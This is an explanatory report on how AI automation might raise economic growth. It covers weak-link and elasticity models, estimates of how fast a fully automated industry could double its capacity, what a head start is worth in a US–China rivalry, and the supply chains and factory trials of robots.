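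Reaching either ceiling also takes a vast amount of AI work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI research, where the inputs are human researchers and the computing power that runs automated ones. More capable AI raises the ceiling, but research output approaches it only as the supply of AI work grows. By the paper's formula, with 95% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, AI work equal to 100 times the human workforce would multiply output by about 87, and 1,000 times the workforce would multiply it by about 294. More efficient software can provide some of the added AI work, and the rest requires more chips.

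### Two models of the whole economy

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models an economy with an intelligence sector and a physical sector. A task belongs to the intelligence sector if someone could do it remotely. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical because the person has to be there, even though all three demand a lot of thought. Each sector has its own capital, and workers move freely between the sectors.

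AI may eventually replace people in every intelligence task, but each further unit of intelligence adds less output than the last, an effect that Kording and Marinescu call saturation. In a car factory, one of their examples, smarter controllers can speed up the line and reduce scrap until the machines' mechanical limits, safety rules and the pace of the slowest station prevent further gains. Meanwhile, workers crowd into the physical sector. In their baseline simulation, wages first rise and then fall. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation phase and level off later.

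Saturation follows from the assumption that the two sectors are complements. When Kording and Marinescu treat them as substitutes instead, output can keep growing even though physical production is fixed. Their evidence that the sectors are complements includes the harm that school closures did to pupils during the Covid-19 pandemic and the modest growth that came from steadily cheaper computers. They also cite findings that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. This is weak evidence about AI, because the findings cover only the human range of intelligence and measure success within a society, not how much its output would grow with much better engineering.

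In Jones and Tonetti's model, human labour limits output, rather than fixed physical inputs. Machines accumulate as firms invest, but some tasks still need people because no machine can yet do them cheaply. Firms automate a task once a machine costs less than a worker. Machines improve faster than people, so productivity in a task grows faster after it is automated. Automation also speeds up research, which produces new ideas that lead to more automation.

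Jones and Tonetti's two simulations differ mainly in how quickly machines improve. In the first, the productivity of machines keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of workers, which is their estimate of the gap in American private business since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, more extreme one, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes unbounded around 2060.

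Growth is unbounded in the equations, but in reality land, energy or raw materials would presumably stop it at some point. Explosive growth also requires automating every essential task. If people must always do about 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to around 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume workers improve. In the slower simulation, the path with full automation and the path with some permanently human tasks look the same for 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from ordinary growth figures which path the economy was on.

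Other runs of the model produce faster growth. Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth of 13% in the extreme case. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor that criticises the model, dates that growth to 2040. Even the extreme case doesn't describe the actual American economy, because growth in the March version starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate.

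Jones also makes a historical argument for caution, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the blog of the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers did not change that long-run rate. Each may only have kept growth from slowing, and AI may do the same. But all those technologies left many tasks to people. Jones accepts in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that AI combined with robots might not, and that growth could then accelerate.

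### Where the numbers come from

Jones and Tonetti based their σ of 0.3 on studies of how firms substitute between machines and workers. Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed that research, argue for a mean of 0.3, while two other papers give estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper bounds because firms replace workers partly by automating more tasks, whereas σ describes substitution between tasks when the set of automated tasks is fixed. Kording and Marinescu also took their elasticity from this literature, using an estimate for manufacturing. Substitution between machines and workers is an uncertain guide to substitution between physical work and thought, since many factory workers do physical work.

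Spending on computers provides a separate check. Computing power has grown enormously since the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern, because the price of an increasingly plentiful input then falls faster than its use rises. But the data were released in December 2024, so they miss most of the recent boom in AI spending. Ordinary computers also do only parts of a job, and the pattern might be different for systems that could do whole jobs.

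The history of automation was harder to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises sources, to list the essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and to estimate what fraction of each task machines were doing at various dates. The average estimate for private business was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. For motor vehicles, they told the tool to list only tasks that already existed in 1950. This matches the economic model's fixed set of tasks but leaves out work that new technology created.

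The forecasts are sensitive to these answers. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, the advantage of machines over workers in private business would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

Jones and Tonetti have also changed their value for σ. It was 0.5 in their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), 0.3 in the March paper and 0.2 by July, according to Bayesian Investor. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the fixed-input ceiling from 2.5 times to 1.26 times if cognitive work is 60% of costs, and from 400 times to 42 times if 95% of tasks are automated and workers are free to move. Existing evidence supports a σ below 1 reasonably well, but it does not settle which of these values to use.

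### Ways around the limit

A finite gain may still be very large. If output grew to 2.5 times its starting level over a decade, growth would average 9.6% a year, which no economy as rich as the United States has sustained. A country that achieved this while its rivals grew at 2% or 3% would gain a great deal of power relative to them, even without a growth explosion.

σ might also rise over time. Firms can redesign products and services to use more of what has become cheap, as banks did when they moved customers from branches to phones. Kording and Marinescu allow for this possibility, and they describe the dispute between AI experts and economists as largely one about substitutability. Economists who expect a mild effect can assume that thought and physical work are complements, while people who expect a transformation can assume that one readily replaces the other.

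In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model more than to its numbers. He was responding to the January draft, but most of his points also apply to the March version. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. If welders are the bottleneck, a better welding robot would be very valuable. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no stock of digital workers that investment could expand. It treats people and machines as alternatives within each task, so a better machine never makes a worker faster at a task that still needs a person.

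An example of that last objection is an electrician whose AI assistant finds the fault at once. A human still does the task, but its output rises. Coey acknowledges that suggesting these features is much easier than building a model with them, which he did not do, so the size of their effect is unknown. The extreme simulation partly addresses his objections by letting machines improve much faster.

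*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, gives some support to the idea that bottlenecks prompt the improvements that relieve them. Machines in this model improve with data from the tasks they perform. When tasks are complements, automation keeps increasing because the productivity of machines in the tasks next in line for automation keeps pace with the rest. This could ease bottlenecks where machines lack data, as they may in household work or warehouse picking, but it would help less in a shipyard that lacks dry docks. Effort aimed at a bottleneck can also take a long time to produce results. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for such vehicles in 2005.

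General-purpose robots would change the problem more fundamentally, because the physical input would no longer be fixed. The production function has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Once intelligence is unlimited, output therefore grows as fast as the physical input. The economy would grow by 3% a year if that input did, or by 30% a year if robots and factories could expand that quickly.

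Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. On this view, Jones and Tonetti's elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. But another input, such as energy, would then become the limit, and an elasticity would still matter for the new set of inputs. The forecast also depends on AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks carrying over to physical work, but Jones and Tonetti think people will be needed for several more decades to rewire renovated buildings or look after patients with dementia.

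Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, shows how growing inputs would feed back into AI. Part of the economy's output goes into chips and AI research and part into other capital, such as buildings and machines. The larger economy can then invest more in both. The model includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of increasing capital quickly. Users can also add an input that never grows, such as land, and choose whether workers displaced by AI all move to other tasks or all leave the labour force. That choice matters a lot because the two ceilings are so far apart.

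GATE does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so it cannot show what happens if AI can automate programming long before plumbing. Its users also set the adjustment costs, substitutability and requirements for full automation, so it is useful for tracing what those assumptions imply but provides no independent evidence that robots or factories can multiply quickly.

### National output and military power

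If tasks are complements and some of them depend on scarce people or machines, better AI by itself raises national output by a finite amount. Further growth depends on how fast the scarce inputs can grow or how quickly AI can take over their work. The models differ widely on how large the finite gain is and how long it would take.

These economic results do not translate directly into military power. GDP adds up all goods at their prices, while an armed force needs particular goods at a particular time. The estimates of σ also come from economies that had years to adjust. In the middle of a war, a missile factory that runs short of rocket motors cannot replace them with better software, and it has no time to retrain office workers as technicians. Its σ may be close to zero for months. If σ is exactly zero, the fixed-input formula gives no gain, however large a share of costs goes to intelligence.

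Cost shares can also badly understate AI's value in war, because they reflect what buyers pay for an input in a peacetime economy. A codebreaking program might account for a negligible part of a defence budget and still reveal where an enemy fleet is going. The outcome of a war also depends on each side's capabilities relative to the other's, whereas economic output is an absolute quantity.

Weak links also make an economy more vulnerable to attack. Jones points out that they may speed up AI's dangers even as they delay its benefits, because damage to one essential link can do great harm. With software at 2% of GDP and σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of software would add 2% to output, but an attack that disabled 90% of it would cut output by about 15%. A country with few factories could therefore use AI to damage a rival's economy far more than the same AI could expand its own.

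Jones and Tonetti's model also leaves out foreign trade. Everything the economy produces goes to its own consumption, investment or research, so in the model a country with plenty of AI but too few shipyards cannot pay an ally to build its ships.

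## How fast automated industry could expand itself

If robots could do all physical work, factories could add labour by building more robots, and the limits set by fixed physical inputs would begin to rise. How fast they rose would depend on how quickly factories, machines and robots could produce more of themselves. Researchers express this as a doubling time, the time a stock or an output takes to double. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. Several estimates put the doubling time of a fully automated economy at about one year.

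### From better-directed workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the expansion of automated industry into three stages. The paper is a rough research note for Forethought, a group that studies rapid AI progress. They expect the expansion to begin only after AI has started to take over cognitive work, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect and robots take longer to deploy than software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model at once, whereas factories would need years to build the first few million humanoid robots.

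In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A model watches through phones or other sensors, advises each worker in real time and looks for better ways to run the whole plant. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise about tenfold, from three gains that multiply:

- about 2 times from bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best
- about 3 times from running every organisation as well as the top firms
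- about 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to 10. The first gain comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. A reader commenting on the paper relayed David Manheim's objection that this assumes a normal distribution. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, the gain could be larger.

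The threefold gain from better-run firms looks too high. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. In part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to causes that AI could remove, such as poor management. Extra workers and better advice also wouldn't give a car plant more presses or steel, so a tenfold rise without new machines seems unlikely in most industries.

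In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the feedback loop begins. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole could reproduce everything in it, without any single robot having to copy itself. Many of the robots might be humanoid at first, because existing equipment suits human bodies.

The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build things almost atom by atom. Small objects are usually quicker to build than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and rats, which need about six weeks. Nobody has built an industrial equivalent. They also extrapolate the falling cost of robots to the point where 100 trillion robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The doubling time at that point ranges from a few days to less than a second, depending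 on how fast costs fall. A doubling time of less than a second is physically absurd, so the extrapolation is a poor guide at that scale. Robot factories matter more than nanotechnology for a rivalry over the next decade or two.

### Two rough estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred estimate divides the value of existing factories and equipment by the value they add each year. For American manufacturing in 2022, their note gives $5.4bn of capital and $2.6bn of value added, but both figures should be in trillions. Opportimes (2026), using Commerce Department data, gives value added of $2.65 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which Davidson and Hadshar cite, valued the fixed assets of hotels and other accommodation alone at $579 billion, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, and manufacturing can't have held less than 1% of that. In FRED's *Quarterly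 Financial Report* (2025), a narrower measure of manufacturers' plant and equipment was already $1.17 trillion in 2000.

The misprint doesn't affect the ratio, which is about 2.1 years. This is how long factories would take to make capital worth as much as their own if their output stayed constant. The ratio would be closer to 1.8 years using the value added of $3.04 trillion in the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2025). If every new machine were put to use immediately, growth would compound and the doubling time would be 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

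Davidson and Hadshar instead start from a doubling time of two years and adjust it. Building a factory takes time, and the ratio leaves out labour, which is roughly half the cost of making capital goods, so both factors lengthen the estimate. But automated plants could run day and night, which would shorten it, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

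Their other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Two corrections lengthen this estimate. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owner would have to recover that cost in one year, so the charge would be ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, but they now take one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become minor at a doubling time of about two years, which gives a range of one to two years. Cheap AI engineers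 and managers might then halve the cost of making a robot, which would bring the estimate back to about a year or less.

They rightly trust this second method less, because it uses a wage from an economy where labour is scarce, and that wage would fall as robots multiplied. A five-month payback therefore shows that the first robots would be very profitable, not that industry could double its stock of them in five months. The first method is flawed too, because it counts medicines and frozen food as if they could become machine tools and leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturing depends on. Their appendix concludes, less precisely than the main text, that early doubling times would probably be "a few years, rather than months or decades".

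### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, deals with both weaknesses of the first method by tracking what each industry buys from every other. It uses a table with a column for each industry. The column for aluminium smelting lists the electricity, ore and machining behind each dollar of aluminium, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow if it reinvests everything.

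An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines and the other generates electricity. A factory needs one installed machine and half a unit of electricity to make one machine a year. A power station needs two installed machines to generate one unit of electricity a year.

Suppose the economy has 200 machines, with 100 in factories and 100 in power stations. The power stations generate 50 units of electricity a year, exactly enough for the factories to make 100 machines, so the stock grows at 50% a year. If new machines start work at once and are split evenly between factories and power stations, the stock doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 years. If 10% of machines wear out each year, the growth rate falls to 40% and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

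Growth is slower at first with any other division of the machines. With 150 in power stations and 50 in factories, much of the electricity goes to waste and the factories make only 50 machines a year, so growth starts at 25%. It reaches 50% only when enough new machines have gone into the factories.

For a real economy, let x be the list of every industry's output. Matrix A records the goods that each industry uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each industry must hold per unit of output. With no consumption and no trade, all output has one of three uses:

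x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which this equation has a solution with every industry's output above zero. That solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

### Results for the American economy

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applied the method to the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He found that a fully automated economy using the same production methods could double its output about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly, largely because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out.

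Binder replaces people in the model with a robot industry and a computing industry. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body, working nearly all the time, does the work of about four people, and that one $425,000 server installation does the thinking of about 130 people. The table shows doubling times in years, converted from the growth rates in part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row adds a constraint to those above it.

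| | Current operating hours | Wartime shifts | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Paying for robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Twice the capital needed for mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in building and installing | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Spending part of output on consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots and computers have little effect on how fast the economy grows, because they are a small part of its capital, which also includes steelworks, power stations and construction equipment. Consumption has the largest effect. In his August article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half of its output, with the supply of consumer goods doubling at the same pace. A country could reinvest more, but that would be a political choice, which can't be predicted from production data.

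Results are similar for other rich economies. On coarser tables with free labour, the doubling time is 1.3 years for the United States, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany. Binder couldn't find reliable Chinese data. He said in reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he would expect China to be somewhat faster, because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

### The slow first doubling

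The American economy couldn't begin growing at its maximum rate because, like the invented economy with too many power stations, it has the wrong mix of industries. It has plenty of shops, offices and hospitals but few factories that make machines for other factories. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be about 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from under 5% to nearly 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%.

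Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change industry by industry while keeping consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity is the slowest essential industry to grow because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. It takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Wartime shifts cut the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. Robot numbers rise from almost nothing to tens of millions in the first few years.

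The model assumes that a planner makes every decision and knows exactly where to invest. In the wartime-shift scenario, the share of output going to investment passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, which Binder himself calls unrealistic. Even if the economy invests at most 30% of its output, and new plant takes a year to start working, electricity still doubles in under seven years.

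Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* provides a check based on past surges in demand rather than input-output tables. These include mobilisation for the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. With the same speed-up, production of established types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months, with human engineers and managers in charge. This is evidence that output of one product can grow rapidly, but not that power stations, mines and steelworks would keep up.

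### Whether the assumptions hold

Everything above depends on full automation. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since remote work already includes spatial reasoning and real-time control. Technicians have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which shows that a good enough controller can do skilled physical work through a machine. But those technicians had a lifetime of experience handling objects, and robots have much less data to learn from. Jones and Tonetti expect people to remain necessary for some physical tasks for decades. Binder accepts that forecasts of slow growth may be right, but says they would then be predictions about technology, not economics. Someone who reposted a podcast with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion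 is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

Binder relies on displaced workers moving into the tasks that still need people, which is also what raises the ceiling in the weak-link models. If people still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. That takes a little over four years at one doubling a year, and he expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. But retraining may be too slow. For example, a country with a few thousand qualified inspectors of reactor welds can't multiply them by 20 in four years.

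Construction delays slow growth but don't stop it. With wartime shifts, the doubling time rises from about 10 months to 17 if the materials in new structures wait two years on average before the structures are finished. Because builders add materials gradually, the average wait is only about half the construction time, so a two-year wait implies four-year projects. Tesla, by comparison, built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose an economy's capital could produce its own value in a year, but each new machine takes another year to enter service. That economy would grow at a continuous rate of 57% a year, and doubling the productivity of its capital would raise the rate only to 85%.

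Binder's delays cover only building time. He excludes the multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers because they reflect a queue of orders rather than how long the equipment takes to make. That is reasonable for an economy that has already rebuilt itself around heavy industry, but at the start every investor would have to wait in the same queues.

Chips may be the most serious of these early shortages. One commenter on the series thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be very hard, however much was spent. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, but said he hadn't investigated the question in detail. He takes his estimate of the computing needed to replace a worker from a study whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, but he tests costs only ten times higher than his central figure. At that higher cost, the doubling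 time with wartime shifts is 1.5 years.

Raw materials look less restrictive than many people assume. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, argued that people who predict such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would still allow. Binder calculates that mining is about 1% of output and that poorer ores of copper and other metals would take only about two percentage points off a growth rate of nearly 80%. Oil is the exception, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Relying on solar power or nuclear plants instead would lengthen the doubling time from about 10 months to 17 or 18. Binder later agreed with a critic that the four hours of battery storage in his solar case were not enough. His figures are also for resources worldwide, and a country at odds with its suppliers may not be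 able to buy what it needs.

Regulation is harder to model. Binder argues that automated industry could grow almost anywhere, so if one state or country banned it, its neighbours would get rich instead. *Explosive growth from AI automation* likewise concludes that blocking such growth would generally take lasting global coordination. These are good reasons to doubt that regulation would halt growth permanently, but even a delay can change the outcome of a rivalry between two countries. If permits and lawsuits held one country back for two years, a rival that doubled its output every year would quadruple it in that time.

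Assuming the methods of 2017 probably understates how fast automated industry could grow. Automated plants wouldn't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Firms would also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a 30-year machine makes little sense in an economy that will be thousands of times larger before the machine is half worn out. They might even return to old methods. In 1947 American industry used more workers and less machinery for each unit of output, and with free labour that economy could have grown more than twice as fast as today's. Part 3 combines such changes into a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling. Binder says that several of these changes depend on very uncertain parameters, and estimates of how firms respond to small changes in wages may not hold when the cost of labour falls by more than 90%.

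The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises theories in which growth accelerates because of new ideas. This criticism is weaker against Binder's doubling time than against earlier forecasts, because Binder's figure doesn't depend on new ideas once robots can do the work.

Part 1 assumes a closed economy, and part 2 keeps net exports at their present level. The model therefore treats a machine tool that an American firm buys from Japan as something American industry could make on the same terms. This makes the calculation too optimistic for the United States if imports stop, because the country would first have to learn to make such tools. The calculation is too pessimistic if allies could supply more of them, because imported machinery could shorten the slow first doubling.

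### What a head start is worth

Suppose that two countries follow the same path of growth but one begins earlier. If output doubles every T months, a lead of L months multiplies the leader's output by 2^(L/T). To match a rival whose industry started out R times as large, the leader needs a lead of

L = T × log₂ R

If industrial capacity doubles every year, it grows fourfold during a two-year lead. Matching a rival that starts with three times the industrial base takes a lead of 12 × log₂ 3, or about 19 months. The table gives the lead needed, in months, for other cases.

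| Rival's starting base | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times the leader's | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 times | 10 | 19 | 32 |
| 10 times | 20 | 40 | 66 |

China's manufacturing value added is about 1.6 times America's. If industrial capacity doubled every year, an American lead of eight months would make up the difference. Faster growth would shorten the lead needed, so the starting base would matter less.

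The slow first doubling makes a short lead much less useful. If output takes four years to double and grows steadily, a 19-month head start adds only about 32% to output. A country with a third of its rival's industry would still be far behind when the rival began its own expansion. It would catch up only some years later, when both economies had sped up to about one doubling a year. Until then, the rival would have more factories, and more weapons if it chose to build them.

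The calculation also assumes that both countries reinvest the same share of their output. Suppose instead that they start with equal industries, the leader reinvests half of its output, and the rival reinvests all of its output and so grows twice as fast. A lead of 19 months then disappears 19 months after the rival starts.

Growth might also accelerate as an economy gets larger, since more output pays for more research. The largest economy would then keep extending its lead and could eventually produce nearly everything in the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers this plausible but finds that being the largest isn't enough, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States produces well under half today, though it and its allies together produce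 more than half.

### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI. Software can cross a border in minutes, and a country that is behind in AI can copy published methods, train on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself. If it caught up within months, it would begin its industrial expansion soon after the leader. The growth calculations suggest that the size and mix of its factories, and the share of output it reinvested, would then matter more than who started first.

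China is well placed on each of these. Besides having a larger manufacturing sector, it leads in machinery and basic metals, two of the industries the American economy would have to expand most. It already invests about 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. Its government can also approve plants quickly and hold back consumption in a way voters elsewhere might not accept. The Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap* reports that eight Chinese government departments issued a plan in January 2026 for pilot production lines and training grounds to bring AI into factories. In November 2026, a Forethought (2026) podcast discussed whether American dominance in space launch could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

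But a follower can use its factories this way only if it gets good enough AI and enough chips to run it. China is short of advanced chips, and the United States could keep its best models private. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to leak much less once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know anything worth stealing. On that view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Trade would be especially important for a small country, which would need imported machines and materials for the first doublings.

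Forethought expects AI to spread by default, though it calls this the most uncertain part of its analysis. American AI would be most valuable where it could direct workers and machines, and most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. In Forethought's example, German workers follow an American model's instructions to build better robots in existing German factories. The first self-copying plants would then be in Germany, and the plants they built might be too. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German firms could keep most of the profit.

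## Robots and machine tools

To build better robots from an American model's instructions, German workers would need the motors, gears and machine tools. Companies in Japan, Europe and China make most of these. AI can improve a robot's control software within months, but it does much less to increase the supply of parts.

### The parts of a robot

A control model is a neural network that takes in camera images, joint positions and an instruction, and outputs movement commands many times a second. Engineers usually train it on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, then let it practise. Each joint is moved by an actuator, which in most designs combines a fast but weak electric motor with gears that reduce the speed and increase the force. Factory integration means fitting a robot to its job, which includes adding grippers and safety fences and connecting the robot to the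 rest of the production line.

| Part | How far AI helps | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Control model | AI supplies nearly all of it | American and Chinese AI and robot companies |
| Motors | Better designs, but factories still need winding machines and magnets | Japan, Europe and increasingly China |
| Gears and screws | Software can correct for some play in cheaper gears | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco (Japan), Schaeffler (Germany), Leaderdrive (China) |
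| Sensors | Better vision software gets more out of cheap cameras | Sony (Japan) in image sensors, Hesai and RoboSense (China) in laser scanners |
| Batteries | Faster search for new chemistries, which take years to reach mass production | China, then South Korea and Japan |
| Factory integration | Quicker programming and simulation, but people still install the equipment | Mostly local engineering firms |

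Precision gears are hard to make in larger numbers. Many robot joints use a strain wave gear, in which an oval plug presses a thin steel ring against the inside of a rigid one. If the flexible ring has 200 teeth and the rigid ring has 202, a full turn of the motor moves the joint by only two teeth, so the gear multiplies the motor's torque about 100 times, minus losses to friction. The gear has almost no play, so an arm can return to the same point within a fraction of a millimetre. But the thin ring bends twice with every turn of the motor and has to survive this for years, which requires very good steel, careful heat treatment and accurate grinding.

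Humanoids would need many more of these gears. A typical factory arm has six joints, so the roughly 600,000 factory robots installed in 2025 needed at most about 3.6 million joint gears. The design Tesla has shown for its Optimus humanoid has 14 rotating joints with strain wave gears and 14 linear actuators with precision screws, so a million Optimus robots would need 14 million gears. Designers can avoid part of this demand by using simpler gears. The Chinese company Unitree puts planetary gears in its small humanoids and relies on control software to compensate for the lost precision, which is enough for walking and dancing but probably not for fine assembly.

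China's advantage in robot parts is largely price. Allied companies could supply almost all the parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot, but Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts would cost about $131,000 without Chinese suppliers, compared with about $46,000 with them.

### What control models can do in a factory

In March 2026 the Chinese electronics and car company Xiaomi reported a three-hour test of humanoid robots in its car factory. The robots fitted nuts on both sides of a workpiece, kept up with the line's fastest pace of 76 seconds a cycle, and got both sides right 90.2% of the time. Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles, so the robots failed on at least one side roughly every 13 minutes, which is far too often for a line to run unattended.

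The American company Figure has published a longer record, though from 2025. Its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture, or about 72 an hour. The intended cycle of 84 seconds for three parts would give about 129 an hour if the line never paused. Figure's goal was to place more than 99% of parts correctly. At 72 parts an hour, a robot with 99% accuracy would make a mistake about every 83 minutes. It would need about 99.9% accuracy to average fewer than one mistake per ten-hour shift.

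Robots seem to improve with practice. Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, reported in November 2025 that letting a model learn from its own attempts more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. One of the company's robots made espresso for 13 hours. These results come from the company itself, which can choose which tests to publish.

Breakdowns are a separate problem from mistakes. Makers of ordinary factory arms quote average times between breakdowns in the tens of thousands of hours, while humanoid makers rarely publish a comparable number. One of them, Figure, reported that the forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, failed most often in its robots at BMW.

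The Chinese maker UBTech told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that its factory humanoids were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at jobs such as stacking boxes and checking quality. A robot that worked three times a person's hours at that rate would replace 0.9 to 1.5 workers. Davidson and Hadshar assumed six in their payback calculation, and Binder assumed about four. Binder also assumed a body costing $30,000. Unitree already lists its H2 humanoid at $29,900 and the smaller G1 at $13,500, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). The price of the body is therefore no longer the main obstacle. How much a robot can do in an hour and how long it runs without help matter more, and both depend heavily on AI.

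### Where factories install robots, and whose robots they are

In the usual statistics, an industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine that does a fixed job such as welding or moving parts. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 5 million at work in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). The table gives its figures for new installations.

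| | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | more than 600,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China's share of the total rose from 54% in 2024 to 59%. Installations in the European Union fell by 11% (Popa 2026, "Europe is moving ahead more slowly"). Since Germany accounts for 41% of the EU total, the EU installed about 60,000 robots. Together, the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea therefore installed roughly 165,000, less than half as many as China.

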